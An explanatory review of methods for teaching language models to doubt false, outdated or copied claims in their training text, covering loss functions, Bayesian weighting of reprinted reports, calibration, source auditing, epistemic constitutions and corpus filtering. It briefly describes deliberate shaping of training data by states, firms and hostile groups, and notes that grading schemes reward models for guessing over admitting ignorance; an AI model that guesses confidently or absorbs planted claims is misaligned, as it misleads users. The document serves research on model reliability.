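# Training language models to doubt their own training text: proposals, methods and evidence

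## What it means for a model to doubt its training text

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of text, called the corpus. Most of the corpus comes from the web, and much of what people write on the web is false. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) lists misinformation and deliberate disinformation, along with novels, poems and jokes, which were never meant as fact. Other statements were once true but are now out of date. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) adds that states and businesses now publish material to shape what models learn. It also points to "data voids", topics with so little text that a hostile group can easily become the leading source.

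A model that doubted its training text would treat the factual statements in that text, or *corpus claims*, as open to revision. *Credence* is the probability the model gives to a claim being true. Researchers estimate it from the probability the model puts on the word "True", from how often an answer recurs when they ask the same question many times, or from a percentage the model states in words. These methods can give different results. *Calibrated skepticism* is doubt that matches how often claims of that kind, from that kind of source, turn out false. *Blanket skepticism* lowers credence in all claims alike. *Discernment* means giving true claims higher credence than false ones.

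### What next-token training rewards

Training begins with pretraining, and Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* gives the steps in plain words. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, start out random. The model guesses the next token (a word or a piece of one) in some text. When the guess is wrong, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly towards values that would have got it right. Then it does the same again, trillions of times. Lecture notes from MIT write the quantity that training drives down, the loss, as

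L = E[ −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, p is the probability the model assigned to it given the tokens before it, and E is the average over documents. The penalty grows as the probability assigned to the actual next token falls, and the formula has no term for whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that the data also have no "true/false" label on each statement.

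Suppose, for example, that 100 web pages answer the question of whether cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, and 70 of them wrongly answer yes. Nothing else on the pages distinguishes the wrong ones from the right ones. The model's average penalty on that answer is lowest, at 0.61, when it gives "yes" a probability of exactly 70%. If it gave the correct "no" a probability of 95%, its average penalty would be 2.11, and training would push it away from the truth until it matched the pages.

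In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called such errors "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers with a high likelihood on the training distribution. They wrote 817 questions to elicit these errors. The best model they tried, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, against 94% for a human participant, and the largest models in each family generally did worse than the smaller ones. Their explanation has held up better than these 2021 scores, because developers have since added a good deal of training on top of prediction. *Truthful AI* (2021) argued that GPT-3 probably repeated common falsehoods because it was good at its training task, and *AI Deception* (2023) likewise treats predicting how a text continues and modelling the world accurately as different goals.

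Training does pull a model towards the common answer, but the pull is easy to overstate. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory text still tend to prefer the correct answer. Pages also usually differ in ways that help a model predict their text. A hospital's site and a folk-remedy forum continue the knuckle sentence differently, so a model that can tell them apart predicts both better. The loss therefore rewards learning who writes what, which is part of what a model needs to doubt its training text, but it doesn't reward using that knowledge to answer a plain question truthfully.

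How common a statement is can also be a decent guide to its truth much of the time. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted how many pretraining documents contained the answer to each of a set of factual questions. A small model answering from memory was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) asked three models how often people make statements of a given type, and found that a model's estimate helped predict whether it would rate the statement false. This correlation can't show that the models were using frequency as a stand-in for truth, because true statements may be more common than false ones.

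Doubt about training text is aimed at the errors a model copies from that text, rather than those it makes up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model would produce some falsehoods even if its corpus were error-free. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the corpus, we should expect the model to answer at least 20% of birthday questions wrongly. They don't formally treat errors in the corpus itself, which they only label "garbage in, garbage out".

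### Later training and retrieval

Three more procedures come after pretraining. *Finetuning* continues next-token training on a smaller, chosen set of documents. These may be example answers to users' questions or, in some experiments, documents that assert a planted claim, which is a falsehood that researchers add on purpose. Finetuning can sharply change what a model says about a topic, but it uses the same loss as pretraining, which doesn't measure whether the text is true.

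In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes a whole answer, a grader (a person, another model or a checking program) scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can favour true answers if the grader can recognise them. Kalai and colleagues note that training after pretraining reduces some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But they also show that if a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing always does at least as well as admitting ignorance.

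In *retrieval*, a search system finds documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can read them as it answers. The model's weights don't change.

### Three points at which doubt can act

A model can doubt a document while learning from it. Ordinary pretraining applies the same update rule to a page from a medical journal and a page from a hoax site. A learner with doubt would *internalise* less of the hoax, meaning that it would be less likely to answer later questions as if the hoax were true. To do this, it needs some sign of origin, such as a *source label*, which is text attached to a training document that says or signals where it came from. Alternatively, a separate system can decide what the learner takes in. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) simulates a small model that keeps learning from a stream of news reports, with a second model,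 the judge, approving or rejecting each claim first. With no judge, the small model absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people. When it took in each claim only once, at its first report, it still absorbed 83%, so most of the damage in that simulation came from letting a lie in at all, and extra copies added little.

A model can also doubt its training text when it answers from memory. It no longer has the document, and the prompt may contain only the question. The model has to rely on what training left in its weights: how well the claim fits with other things it has learned, how common the claim is, and perhaps some trace of the kind of page it appears on. It has no list of the documents behind a given answer, so it can't exclude any of them.

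A model can also apply doubt when it reads a retrieved page. It can still inspect the text, often along with an address, an author and a date, and compare it with what it learned in training. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) studies conflicts between what a model learned in training and what it is given at the time of use, using passages written to argue for a wrong answer to an exam question. The address, author and date are useful cues, but anyone can forge them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message even when nothing in the transcript confirms the claim.

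Nothing in the training procedures guarantees that all this is one ability. A model could rightly discount a tabloid article in its prompt but repeat from memory something it learned from the same tabloid during pretraining. So an experiment at one of these points is weak evidence about the other two.

### How much a report should count

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a report should move credence. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10% becomes 1 to 9:

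odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a report is if its claim is true than if it is false. If a newspaper would print a claim with probability 60% if it were true and 20% if it were false, the likelihood ratio is 3. A source that is equally likely to print a claim whether it is true or false has a ratio of 1, and its report should not change a reader's belief in the claim, however confident its tone.

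Suppose a claim starts at 10% and appears in five newspapers, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the five investigated independently, the odds become 1 × 3⁵ to 9, or 243 to 9, which is a probability of about 96%. If four of them reprinted the first, only the first report counts, because the reprints would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. The odds are then 3 to 9, and credence should stop at 25%. A reader who can't tell the two cases apart will give the claim the same credence in both, which will be far off in at least one.

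Copying on this scale is common. Metales and colleagues ran a near-duplicate detector over 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Of 150 linked pairs that they labelled, 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate. The method also missed copies, because the sample left out most of the collection, including the near-copies of many sampled articles, and the detector caught none of the copies that a language model had reworded.

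They then tested whether models treat copies of a report as confirmation. The models had to judge claims about invented people true or false, so they could not rely on memory. Meta's small Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims when given one report and 71% when given three identical reports from three outlets. The rate for Microsoft's phi4 rose from 21% to 90%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, which was not a significant change. The smaller models' answers depended on more than the number of reports. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet, and both it and phi4 accepted fewer with ten copies than with three. All of these models were small or ageing by late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to newer ones.

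Between full independence and pure copying lies a large middle ground, such as two reporters who share a source but each check part of the story. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, work out exact values for a simple case in which each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3.0 independent reports when their errors are unrelated. As the correlation between their errors rises to 0.3, 0.6 and 1, the value falls to 1.7, 1.27 and 1.0. For a claim that starts at 50%, that means ending at about 86%, 74%, 69% or 65%. They also cite an older formula for errors that follow a normal distribution, in which k reports with correlation ρ are worth

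k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, even an unlimited supply of reports never adds up to more than two.

This makes "count each source once" a riskier instruction than it sounds. Shao and colleagues gave it to several current models in cases where the reports shared a source label but erred independently, so following it meant discarding real evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 cases, and the mean squared gap between their answers and the correct probability grew by 0.044.

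Sources can also depend on each other in ways that text matching would miss. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* gives the example of three AI agents that share a document collection or an upstream tool. They can send three differently worded messages that carry little more information than one.

### Why doubt alone is not the aim

A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance, and likewise for every other probability. Kalai and colleagues apply this idea, which they take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, to language models. They argue that next-token training produces a form of calibration by itself. If a model systematically put too much probability on its favoured outputs, scaling that probability down would lower the loss, and training should already have made such a simple improvement. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated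 on Concepts* (2025) extends the argument from the exact wording of answers to their meaning, provided the model in some sense has its confidence available before it begins to answer. Consistent with the theory, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

But the derivation by Kalai and colleagues measures calibration against the training text, which it assumes contains no errors. Without that assumption, the best-fitting model in the knuckle example assigns 70% probability to the false answer, which matches the web exactly. Calibrated skepticism requires the model's probabilities to match the world, and next-token training achieves this only to the extent that the text is correct.

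The *Brier score* measures how close credences come to the truth. For each claim, take the gap between the credence and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), square it, and average over all the claims. Lower is better. Here are four ways of assigning credence to 100 claims of which 80 are true:

| Credence in the 80 true claims | Credence in the 20 false claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
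| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Moving from 0.90 to 0.60 across the board is blanket skepticism, and it makes the score worse. The model now doubts the 20 false claims more, but it pays for that on the 80 true ones. A uniform 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the claims are true, and it gains almost nothing over 0.90. The large improvement comes from telling the claims apart. (The model in the last row isn't even well calibrated, strictly speaking: everything to which it gave 0.95 was true. It is still far more useful than the other three.)

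Some measures of truthfulness don't test whether a model accepts true claims as well as rejecting false ones. Lin and colleagues used a definition under which a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful, so they scored informativeness as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved nearly that way in an experiment by Metales and colleagues. When a note identified three reports as reprints of one wire story, the model accepted none of the lies and none of the true claims. It had accepted 64% of the lies when given a single report and no note. Three reprints provide no more evidence than one report, so the note should have brought the rate back to about 64%, but the model seems to have read it as a warning.

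Doubt can prevent many errors while losing few correct answers. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Its error rate was 49 percentage points lower, but a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank it below o4-mini because it got two points fewer right. The models differ in other ways besides how readily they abstain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of doubt, but it does show why experiments need to count true claims lost as well as false claims avoided.

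### Four transfer tests

A model can learn to reject a list of false claims without learning anything about doubt. *Transfer tests* check for this by using claims, sources, topics or tasks that were not in the training meant to teach doubt. Suppose that training used true-or-false questions to show a model that a vitamin shop's website often makes false claims about health.

The easiest extension is to **new claims from a known source**. The experimenter asks about statements from the shop's site that training never covered. A model that has only memorised the debunked claims will fail. The test must also include true statements from the site, because otherwise a model that rejects everything the shop publishes will pass.

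When a model meets **a new source**, one that training never rated, it can't rely on the name and must judge the source by more general signs, such as whether the site sells what it recommends or cites any studies. This case matters most in practice because nobody can label every site in advance.

Testing on **a new topic** shows whether doubt learned on health claims carries over to subjects such as history or tax law. More doubt is not necessarily better, because a shop that makes false health claims may still be accurate about its own opening hours. An experimenter therefore has to know how often claims on the new topic are false and check whether the model's credence follows that rate.

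**A new task** might be to summarise the shop's page, advise a customer, or choose which search results to open. A model may give a dubious claim a 20% probability when someone asks for a number, and then write a confident paragraph that relies on it.

Even a simple tool that works well in one setting can work poorly in another. Metales and colleagues built a detector that recognises a reworded copy by its lack of new names and figures. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites. On 63 real pairs of articles that people had judged to come from the same source, it caught 17%, because journalists who rework a wire story usually add details.

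A model can also score well by learning a shortcut. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, to accept false statements in its prompt. The measured rate of belief rose to about 0.9, but the rate of belief without citing the prompt stayed at or below 0.2. The paper attributes most of the effect to the model following a tag. Training a model to doubt could similarly teach it only to distrust text with a certain label.

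It is also hard to ensure that a claim is new to a pretrained model, since it may have appeared anywhere in the web text the model was trained on. Experimenters can solve this by inventing people and events, but claims about them can only test how a model weighs its sources, not whether it would detect that a claim conflicts with everything else it has learned. In the judge experiments, the models accepted truths and lies about invented people at nearly the same rates, because the reports were almost all they had to go on.

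## Proposals: opposing auditors, written rules for belief, and penalties on authority

One way to give a model more to go on is to have a second model look for reasons to distrust a claim and the sources behind it. *Adversarial source auditing* is a name for this family of procedures, which has no standard version. An audit would run roughly as follows:

1. Take a claim the model makes, such as that a certain herb lowers blood pressure, and record the model's credence in it.
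2. Find the documents the claim rests on.
3. Have an opposing model attack those documents. It might look for a financial interest, a retraction, a later study that failed to repeat the result, or signs that several documents copied one original.
4. Have a judge, either a person or a third model, read the attack and any reply, and revise the credence.

Suppose the judge starts with 10% credence in the claim about the herb, and five websites repeat it. If the judge treats them as independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, credence rises to about 96%, as it did with the five newspapers. Then the opponent finds that all five sites copied a press release from a company that sells the herb. The five now count as one report. The company would probably have put out much the same release if the herb did nothing, so that report might have a ratio of 1.2, and credence should end near 12%.

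An opponent told to attack a claim will nearly always find a weak spot, even in a true claim. How much the judge should change its credence depends on how often attacks succeed against true and false claims. If the opponent finds a serious flaw in 80% of false claims and 30% of true ones, credence that starts at 50% should fall to 27% when the attack succeeds and rise to 78% when it fails. If the opponent finds a flaw in 95% of both, the result should not change the judge's credence.

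A judge that lowers its credence after every attack will end up doubting everything, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it read the note about reprints. Anyone who builds an auditor therefore has to test it on true claims as well.

### From quotations to opponents

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) made an early suggestion of this kind in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They trained GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to answer questions and support each answer with a word-for-word quote from a page that Google Search returned. Human raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it. The system did not screen pages for reliability.

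Raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers to one set of factual questions both plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Lin and colleagues wrote to elicit common falsehoods, 59% of its answers met that standard, but only 22% were truthful and informative. For example, GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The quote was real, and some raters accepted it as support.

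Menick and colleagues didn't think a list of trusted sites would fix this. Even Wikipedia has errors, and no list would cover every claim people ask about. They suggested helping human judges with techniques such as *debate*, in which two models argue opposite sides, or *amplification*, in which models help a person with the parts of a hard question. They also proposed an opponent that looks for quotes against the claim. If an answer cites one convincing study, the opponent could cite failed attempts to repeat it.

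They thought an opponent could also help with negative claims. A short quote can't show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, but the claim could stand if the opponent found no counterexample. As in the 80% and 30% example, a failed search is stronger evidence when the opponent is better at searching. The researchers suggested all of this but built none of it.

### Agents that argue over documents

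MADAM-RAG, a later system that Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, comes closer to a test. It gives each retrieved document to a separate *agent*, here a copy of the same language model with its own prompt, which answers the question from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation. The agents then receive this explanation and can keep or change their answers, for up to three rounds.

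The researchers compared this with the usual method of putting every document into one prompt. They tested both on 1,000 questions from FaithEval, where the documents conflict but only one answer is right, and 500 from their own set, RAMDocs. A RAMDocs question can have several right answers, because a name like Michael Jordan belongs to more than one person, and its documents can include irrelevant and false ones. A response counted as correct only if it gave every right answer and no false one.

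| Model | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, separate agents | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The gains on FaithEval are large. GPT-4o-mini scored 31% with no documents, less than that when it read the conflicting documents together, and more when it read them separately. On RAMDocs the gains are small, and every system still fails on most questions. All three models are old by late 2026, and a newer one might handle the single prompt much better.

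It's less clear that the debate itself caused the improvement. Llama gained 15.8 points over the single prompt on FaithEval, but most of that gain came before any agent had responded to another. Continuing the debate past its first round added only 5.3 points. Reading the documents separately and then having an aggregator compare the answers seems to account for most of the improvement, and the aggregator itself contributed 19 points. On RAMDocs, the aggregator made the answers more precise but tended to leave out slightly more of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues think this is a worthwhile tradeoff when documents conflict, though the loss would turn into blanket skepticism if it grew.

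They also took 200 questions with two right answers, each supported by one document, and added one, two or three documents promoting a false answer. Accuracy with the single prompt fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell, but it stayed higher for each number of false documents. Giving every document its own agent stops the most repeated answer from crowding out the rest, but it doesn't give the aggregator a way to identify which agent has a false document.

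The researchers made the false documents by taking real passages and replacing the right answer with a plausible wrong one, so neither style nor apparent origin showed which documents were false. An opponent had no conflict of interest or poor track record to uncover. The experiment is good evidence for reading conflicting documents one at a time, but weak evidence about whether models can audit sources.

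### Finding the documents behind a memorised claim

With retrieval, the documents are already in the prompt, so an opposing auditor can start challenging them at once. A claim from the model's memory comes with no documents, so the auditor first has to establish where it came from. Asking the model may not help. *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2023) shows a conversation in Hebrew about the effects of drinking too little water, in which ChatGPT gave a general description of itself and its training data instead of naming its sources.

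Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (*DataDignity*, 2026) tested how well outside tools can trace a model's answer to its source. They assembled 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles, written by language models, about invented people, places, events and ideas. They then trained nine open models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and reworded versions of them. Because the models should have known nothing about these subjects beforehand, the researchers knew which article each answer should trace back to.

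The researchers asked the models questions that had not appeared in the training text. A tracing tool received each answer, sometimes with the question, and ranked all the articles by how likely they were to support the answer. The tool scored a hit if the right article, or a version that kept its facts, was in the top ten. To make this harder, they added "anti-documents", which kept an article's subject, style and much of its wording but dropped or changed the facts that answered the questions. A tool that only looks for similar text will rank these highly.

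Even when the researchers picked the best of eleven text-search methods for each model and type of question, search found a right article for only 37% of answers on average. Their own tool reached 52%. It is a small network that they trained to match answers with supporting articles, using both the text and the target model's internal activity, and they tested it on articles outside the network's own training set. How they worded the question mattered a great deal:

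| Type of question | Best text search | Trained tracing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Wrapped in a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Key words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Indirect or in several steps | 12.0% | 17.7% |

The last row is the most worrying for an audit. People often rely on a fact without asking for it directly, for instance when they ask for advice that depends on it. In the tested condition closest to this, the tool missed the source more than 80% of the time.

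Real training text is even harder, because each invented fact came from one article and its variants, whereas thousands of pages may contain the claim about cracking knuckles, and there may be no single document to find. Li and colleagues also warn that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, but doesn't prove that the model learned the answer from it.

Shaier and colleagues think a citation is useful if it supports the answer, even when the model learned the claim elsewhere. This seems right for a single claim. To find out whether the herb works, an auditor could skip tracing the model's belief to its source and search for the best current studies, including ones published after training ended. Tracing is more useful for deciding what else to doubt. If the model got the claim from a herb seller's website, it may have picked up fifty other claims there, and a search for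 studies of this herb won't reveal them.

The auditor also needs a way to grade the sources it finds. Shaier and colleagues propose automatic checks of when a source appeared, whether it is credible and unbiased, how often others cite it, whether its author is known, and whether the statement is still relevant. Counting citations is risky because copied reports can all cite one bad original. Forethought's *Design Sketches* propose making it easy to look up an actor's track record on a given topic, which is closer to the information needed to estimate a likelihood ratio.

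Shaier and colleagues also warn that readers tend to trust a statement more when it has a citation, and that many won't check the source. Their paper is an opinion piece and doesn't test a system, but GopherCite's answer about Red Bull shows how a real quotation can lend support to a false claim.

### Written rules for belief

An auditor also needs to know which criticisms are fair. For example, it isn't obvious how much, if at all, an author's job at a drug company should count against a study. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) proposes an *epistemic constitution*, a written set of rules for how a model forms and expresses beliefs. Loi would extend Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow explicit principles, from ethics to the handling of evidence.

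Loi contrasts two kinds of constitution. One, which he calls *Platonic*, has the model judge an argument by its logic and evidence and ignore who made it. The other, which he calls *Liberal*, lets the identity of the speaker count, under rules that people engaged in a shared inquiry could not reasonably reject. ("Liberal" here refers to fair procedures and has nothing to do with party politics.)

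Loi defends the Liberal version by distinguishing claims a reader can check from claims a reader has to take on trust. A reader can check each step of a mathematical proof, so its author doesn't matter. But a reader can't check a hospital's report that forty patients recovered, and much of any web corpus is like that report. Loi argues that who makes such a claim is evidence of whether it is true, particularly when the claim goes against the speaker's own interests.

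The likelihood ratio shows why it matters who publishes a claim. Suppose an environmental group would publish a claim that a carbon tax cuts emissions with probability 90% if the claim were true and 60% if it were false, a ratio of 1.5. A conservative institute might publish the same claim with probability 10% if it were true and 1% if it were false, a ratio of 10. A reader who starts at 50% should move to 60% after reading the first report or 91% after reading the second, even if the two are identical word for word. A model that ignored the publishers' names would have to treat them alike.

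Loi examined how current models handle this in 26 exploratory runs. An auditing model prompted Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o to rate the strength of a short political argument from 0 to 1, then repeated the request with the same text under different names. In one run, an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public debt scored 0.65 with no name attached. It scored 0.60 under the name of a leader of the Social Democrats, a party that usually favours public spending, and the model wrote that the position seemed inconsistent with the party's traditional stance. In another run, an argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 under the name of Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal restraint, because the model treated his change of mind as evidence that the case for reform was strong. The model gave no rule for when an unexpected speaker should raise or lower a rating.

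These runs put all the names into one conversation, so earlier ratings could have influenced later ones. Loi followed them with a preregistered study that used six fixed texts and a separate request for each rating, and collected 2,976 usable ratings from five chat models and one evaluation system. The clearest result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol:

| Argument on US AI policy | Under CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Under College Republicans |
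|---|---|---|
| From national security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| From civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The gap between the columns is 0.28 in the first row and 0.02 in the opposite direction in the second, so the effect of the name depends on the argument it is attached to. If Sol simply preferred one of these groups, the gap would be about the same in both rows. GPT-4o and the evaluation system showed no interaction above 0.05 in any pair tested, but Loi doesn't take this as proof that they ignore names. The study had no ratings without a name, so it can't show whether Sol rated the argument lower when it was attributed to CODEPINK or higher when it was attributed to the Republicans.

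A low rating for CODEPINK isn't necessarily an error in reasoning, since a reader might well doubt that an anti-war group wrote a national-security argument. Loi objects that this doubt about the byline seems to affect the score for the argument, even though a forged name wouldn't make the argument any stronger or weaker. He wants a model to judge separately whether the argument is good, whether the source is credible on the subject, and whether the source really said it.

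His constitution has eight principles. Among other things, a model should state its reasons, give extra weight to statements that required a real sacrifice from the speaker, express confidence that fits the evidence, and change its views for good reasons but not under pressure alone. It should also make clear whether a claim comes from training, inference, the prompt or retrieval. This last requirement is hard to meet for a model that has no record of where it learned things, and the results in *DataDignity* suggest that outside tools can't reliably identify the source either.

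The rule about statements against the speaker's interests would also encourage forgery. Once people know that a model gives extra weight to an oil company's admission about climate change, they have a reason to invent one. Loi limits the rule to statements that are correctly attributed and really do go against the speaker's interests, but a model reading an undated web page often can't verify either condition.

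A defender of the Platonic approach could write the exceptions down in advance, with a rule for each kind of source and each kind of interest. Loi replies that how much people risk by breaking ranks varies so much between institutions and settings that the list would never end. He may be right, but rules that leave so much to judgment are hard to enforce. He accepts that two systems could follow his principles and reach different verdicts. That may be tolerable for political arguments, but for factual claims with known answers, it would be better to run a model under each constitution and compare Brier scores.

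Loi does not specify how a developer should put the rules into practice, and says it may not be possible with current methods. His experiments vary a name in the prompt, so they are weak evidence about whether a model takes account of who wrote a page when it learns from it in training.

### Penalties on authority

A developer who thinks that official sources often mislead could build the distrust into training. The simplest way is to make official documents count for less in the loss:

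L = E[ (1 − λ·a(d)) × L(d) ]

Here L(d) is the ordinary next-token loss on document d, a(d) is a score for how official the document is, from 0 for an anonymous post to 1 for a government report, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.5, a government report counts half as much as an anonymous post.

In the knuckle example, suppose that 20 of the 30 correct pages come from public health bodies, and that the model still cannot tell the pages apart. With λ at 0.5, those 20 pages count as 10, and the best-fitting probability for the wrong answer rises from 70% to 78%. The penalty would help if the health bodies were wrong. If they had instead published 60 of the 70 wrong pages, those 60 would count as 30, and the probability of the wrong answer would fall to 57%.

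The penalty therefore helps only to the extent that official sources are less accurate than others. That may be true of some governments on some topics, such as casualty figures in a war they are fighting. Applied generally, the penalty would discard many well-supported findings, because official bodies run the censuses and many of the disease registries that other sources depend on. A government that wanted to mislead a model could also easily avoid the penalty by publishing through anonymous blogs.

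Another problem is that giving a document less weight makes the model learn less of it, which isn't the same as making the model doubt it. To question a ministry's unemployment figure, a model has to know the figure, that it came from the ministry, and something about the ministry's record. Penalising the whole document weakens all of that knowledge. Favouring all official documents would have similar faults.

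### Cleaning the corpus instead

Developers could remove or rewrite false text before training instead of teaching a model to doubt it. A filter might drop pages that make false claims. A rewriter might turn "cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis" into "many people wrongly believe that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis", or add a date to a statement that may become outdated.

The best argument for filtering is that a model can't repeat a lie it never learned. Filtering doesn't rely on the model carrying its doubt over to new wordings and new tasks, as teaching doubt does. In the simulation by Metales and colleagues, most of the damage came from letting a lie in at all, which supports stopping lies early. People can also inspect a filtered corpus before spending money on training, which is much easier than finding out what a finished model believes.

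An imperfect filter can still help. If 200 of 1,000 claims are false, a filter that removes 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones leaves 720 true and 40 false. This lowers the share of false claims from 20% to about 5%, but it also removes 80 true claims.

But the 40 that remain won't be a random sample. To filter a corpus of this size, a developer would probably use a language model trained on much the same web text. That model will tend to catch crude hoaxes and miss the falsehoods that most pages repeat, which are the ones a newly trained model is most likely to copy. Because the two models share these errors, their agreement is weak evidence that a claim is true. The filter may also have nothing to check claims about obscure people or events against. Somebody still has to work out how to judge sources, but at an earlier stage.

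Removing false claims can also remove useful knowledge. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain because it found an article debunking the idea that they use only a tenth. It found no similar article debunking the claim that Red Bull gives you wings, and Menick and colleagues point out that hardly anyone writes a page to say it doesn't. GopherCite searched the web, but a model answering from memory may similarly need text that explains why a falsehood is wrong. A filter that drops every page mentioning a myth would remove the pages that debunk it too.

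Rewriting avoids this, since the model still learns that the claim exists and that people believe it. But it also makes the rewriter's mistakes very hard to find. If the rewriter "corrects" a true claim, it will probably do so on every page where the claim appears, removing the disagreement between pages that might have led someone to check it. A cautious developer could keep the original text and attach a note, which would make the proposal similar to labelling sources.

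Filtering looks like the better option for plain hoaxes and for topics with very little text, where a few planted pages can dominate, provided someone can check the pages. It helps much less with claims that go out of date. Shaier and colleagues give the example of a model that names Barack Obama as the current US president because many of its documents describe him that way. Those documents were accurate when written, so a filter run at the time should have kept them. A rewriter could have added the year, but the model would still need to recognize that the year had passed and either doubt its answer or look it up.

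## Theory and small models trained on contradictory text

Every proposal so far adds something to ordinary training or to the way a model answers, such as an opponent, a constitution or a filter. These additions would matter less if next-token training already taught models to favour the truth when documents disagree. It doesn't in the knuckle example, but there the only difference between the right and wrong pages was how many there were of each. In a real corpus, errors might also be harder to predict than the truth, come from recognisable kinds of author, or appear together in the same documents. Researchers have built a theory on each of these possibilities and tested it, mostly on small models.

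### Why scattered errors might lose

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program that predicts a text well can also store it in little space, because it only has to record where its predictions fail. Training a model to predict a corpus therefore resembles searching for a short description of it.

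Suppose a corpus contains thousands of algebra problems, each with one right and one wrong solution. A few rules produce all the right solutions. If the wrong ones are random slips, no rule produces them, and a model has to memorise each one. But if every wrong solution makes the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c, the wrong solutions follow a rule as short as the right one. The hypothesis predicts that training will favour right solutions over random errors, but not over consistent ones.

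### A flaw in pairwise tests

The usual test for such a preference compares the probabilities a model assigns to one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Krestnikov shows that this test can indicate a preference where none exists. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.5 to the right answer and 0.05 to each of ten wrong ones. The right answer is then more probable in every pairing, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable.

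He therefore compares the right answer with all the wrong ones together:

family share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)]

The sum covers every wrong answer the program generating the errors could have written. In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or one half. If the corpus contains each problem once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, a model that copies those frequencies will also score 50%. A score above 50% means training gave right answers more weight than their frequency alone would.

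The results depend heavily on the measure used. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one right solution and one containing a random error. The largest model in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, preferred the right solution in 87.4% of pairs, but its family share was only 59.0%. Models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters preferred the right solution in 72% to 89% of pairs, but their family shares were below 50%.

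A weak model assigns some probability to wrong answers it has never seen, and the family share counts all of them, so those low shares don't show that small models prefer errors. Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-parameter model on a related corpus with no errors, and its share was 64% rather than a perfect 100%. The same check at 86 million parameters gave 99.7%, so the 59.0% is easier to trust.

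The flaw also meant that the main evidence in the first version of his paper did not prove that inconsistent errors lose to right answers. Small models trained on one false rule chose the right answer in 47% of pairs, and those trained on two competing false rules chose it in 79%. But the family share was almost the same in both cases, at 47.9% and 47.8%, so the second rule had only split the wrong answers' probability in two.

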